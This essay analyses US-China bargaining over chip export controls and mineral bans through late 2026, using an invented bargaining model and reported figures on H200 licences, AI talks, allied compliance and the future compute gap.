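China can retaliate against US chip controls by withholding minerals. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened those controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In that article's assessment, Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

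Trump and Xi reached the settlement when they met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reports that China paused its newest restrictions on rare earths for a year, while the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 57% to 47% and paused the expansion of its export control list. Each government therefore limited its use of export controls in return for the other doing the same. This is the clearest case since 2022 of the United States bargaining over controls it had imposed alone.

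In the invented bargain over chips worth 100, the lone supplier got 75. Suppose the buyer can now withhold minerals if talks fail, which lowers the supplier's fallback from 60 to 20 while the buyer's stays at 10. That leaves 70 to split evenly, so the supplier gets 20 + 35 = 55 and the buyer gets 45.

| | Supplier's fallback | Buyer's fallback | Supplier gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat over minerals | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
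| Buyer can withhold minerals | 20 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Withholding them also costs the buyer 10 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Supplier finds half the minerals elsewhere | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |

The supplier has the only chips worth buying in every row, but its advantage over the buyer shrinks from 50 to 10 once minerals are included. The last row is the reason for advice like that in the American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), which considers American self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic but argues that second sources and mineral reserves could greatly reduce China's leverage. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warned that such dependencies can take years to undo, and that a coming surge in China's output of ordinary chips could create another. According to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026), American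 chipmakers already get more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China.

Chip supply, by contrast, favors the United States. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to model a crisis over Taiwan and a split between the two economies. In Nash's bargaining solution, a breakdown that hurts both sides shifts the division of gains by half the difference between their losses, toward the side that loses less. If the United States, as the supplier, lost a further 10 in a wider break and China lost a further 27, the U.S. share would rise from 55 to 63.5.

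That recovers less than half of what the minerals took away, though it could recover all of it under other invented costs. The estimate suggests that China would lose more from a long chip war. But we can't tell from it which government would give in first, because a president whose party has just lost an election may find a smaller loss harder to bear.

### The chips that China did not buy

In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip older than its best, with a 25% fee for the US government. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for such licences with case-by-case review. The conditions put American customers first. According to the Federal Register, exporters could send China no more than half as many of a given chip as they shipped to users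 in the United States, and could not divert factory capacity from other customers to fill Chinese orders.

Between December and May, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The H200 has about the same computing speed as an H100, so the approved chips would have added roughly as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026.

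Hardly any of the chips that the United States approved for sale to China arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten companies had clearance by May but had received no chips, and that in July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, Nvidia said it had since stopped shipping H200s to China.

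Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from China as it builds up its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That is plausible, and McGuire had read China's earlier refusal of a weaker chip as a negotiating tactic. But the American fee and conditions may also have put buyers off. Renting may have reduced demand too, since a developer that could rent GB300s in Thailand had little reason to buy a slower chip. If renting was the reason and the November rule really does close it off, requests for H200s should rise in 2027. If requests stay low, Chinese industrial policy is the likelier cause.

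Whatever the cause, low sales undermine one American strategy. Advocates of selling chips to China, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This strategy works only if China buys, whereas the United States can deny China chips without anyone's cooperation.

### Talks on AI that leave out chips

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), written before they met again in Washington in September. In preparatory talks in New York, Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. US trade representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the proposed AI discussions, according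 to Khaama Press.

The September summit produced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an agreement to set up the incident channel. According to a White House fact sheet cited in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the leaders also put into operation a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade, which is to arrange lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, though analysts told the network that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

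Before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that the AI dialogue there would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how that would work or how anyone would monitor it.

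Keeping chips out of the AI talks lets the two governments discuss accidents without first settling their most bitter trade dispute. But it also removes the means of enforcement that the treaty proposals rely on, control over chips, which the United States has so far kept for itself.

China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that the new US rule on remote access to advanced chips departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, however, it extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a ban on sales to American military users remains in force. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, quoted in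 The Straits Times, describes a "re-escalation switch" that Beijing can use if Washington goes further.

Both sides have kept up the pressure since. On 23 November the United States put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist. Sky News Arabia reported that in early December American officials warned that new Chinese regulations could let China seize the assets of companies that comply with US export controls. China accused the United States of double standards. Washington also complains that China has not made rare earths as easy to buy as it promised. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, their fourth meeting of the year.

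### Allies, third countries and China

The United States has dictated a good deal to its allies about the use of American chips. A German data centre that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company now needs American permission for its next shipment. TSMC and Samsung face stricter rules on making advanced chips for designers in China and several other countries. These allies have mostly complied, because they want the chips and American business. They resist more when the United States wants them to give up sales of their own products, as the Dutch are doing over ASML's machines.

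For the five newly restricted countries, the terms came close to an order. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the next day it was on a list of countries whose companies need a licence. It made no threats in return. In *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026), a government spokesperson says that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, another reposted report, says that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials inspect companies in Singapore and that Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply.

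Countries may gain something by complying. Officials from Singapore and the United States agreed to work out practical arrangements for continued access, and BIS will consider each country's export controls and cooperation when it reviews licence applications. Singapore is well placed for this because it tracks how its data centres use advanced chips, which gives it more to offer than a country without such records.

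The exemption for American-owned buyers also shifts business towards American cloud companies. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. He says the rule also affects research institutes and national AI projects that want their own chips. Companies that rent from an American provider will suffer less. The rule therefore makes it harder to own compute, while relying on somebody else's remains fairly easy. That may not last, because Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he meant it, this would cut off the supply that the exemption protects.

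China has had to accept less than it wanted, but it has won concessions for some of its restraint. It cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and it may lose access to most of the ones it rents. In return for not using its minerals controls, it got lower tariffs and, for a time, a pause in new American restrictions. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how far American policy could still change the compute gap. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms in 2030.

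| American policy | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforces controls on renting and smuggling, and withdraws H200 licences | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese chipmaking struggles, the gap is more than three times as large under the strictest American policy as under the most lenient. If it does well, the choice of policy matters much less, and the strictest policy produces the same gap as the most lenient one would if Chinese chipmaking struggled. Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent policy between the two is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. The United States can probably hold China back for several years, but it hasn't been able to do so without consequences for itself.

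### Whether leaders can do the work of an institution

The two presidents are doing some of the work an institution would do. They ended a damaging round of retaliation, they meet often, and each can punish the other at or before the next meeting. As in the cartel example, this can sustain a bargain without a court if each side can tell when the other has cheated.

That condition is the weak point. The Diplomat observed in 2025 that several informal US-China deals had already collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about what they had agreed to. The November rule has revived the problem. China says the rule broke the leaders' understanding, but there is no agreed text detailed enough to settle the dispute and no panel to interpret it. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that different American agencies have "different practices". Beijing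 seems to be treating Trump's word and the Treasury's rule separately, which has kept the truce in place but makes it harder to know what the United States has promised.

The leaders have also kept chips out of their standing bodies. The Board of Trade deals with non-sensitive goods, and by Greer's account the AI dialogue excludes export controls. Disputes over compute therefore go straight to the two presidents. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as they were both in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump has two years left in office, and Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls in the new Congress that arrives in January.

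The tariff truce and China's pause on rare-earth controls both expire on 10 January 2027, the first date to watch. A renewal would show only that the present leaders still want a deal. A lapse caused by an agency acting without the president's backing would be stronger evidence that personal deals cannot bind a government. The best evidence that they can would be a truce that survived a change of president, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has survived many.

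The incident channel will be harder to judge. If neither government uses it for a year, there may have been no serious incidents, or one government may have had an accident and not reported it. An institution with inspectors, or even an agreed definition of a reportable incident, could help show which is true. If either country learned from its own intelligence agencies about an incident the other had not reported, it would have good reason to think the leaders' promise was not enough.
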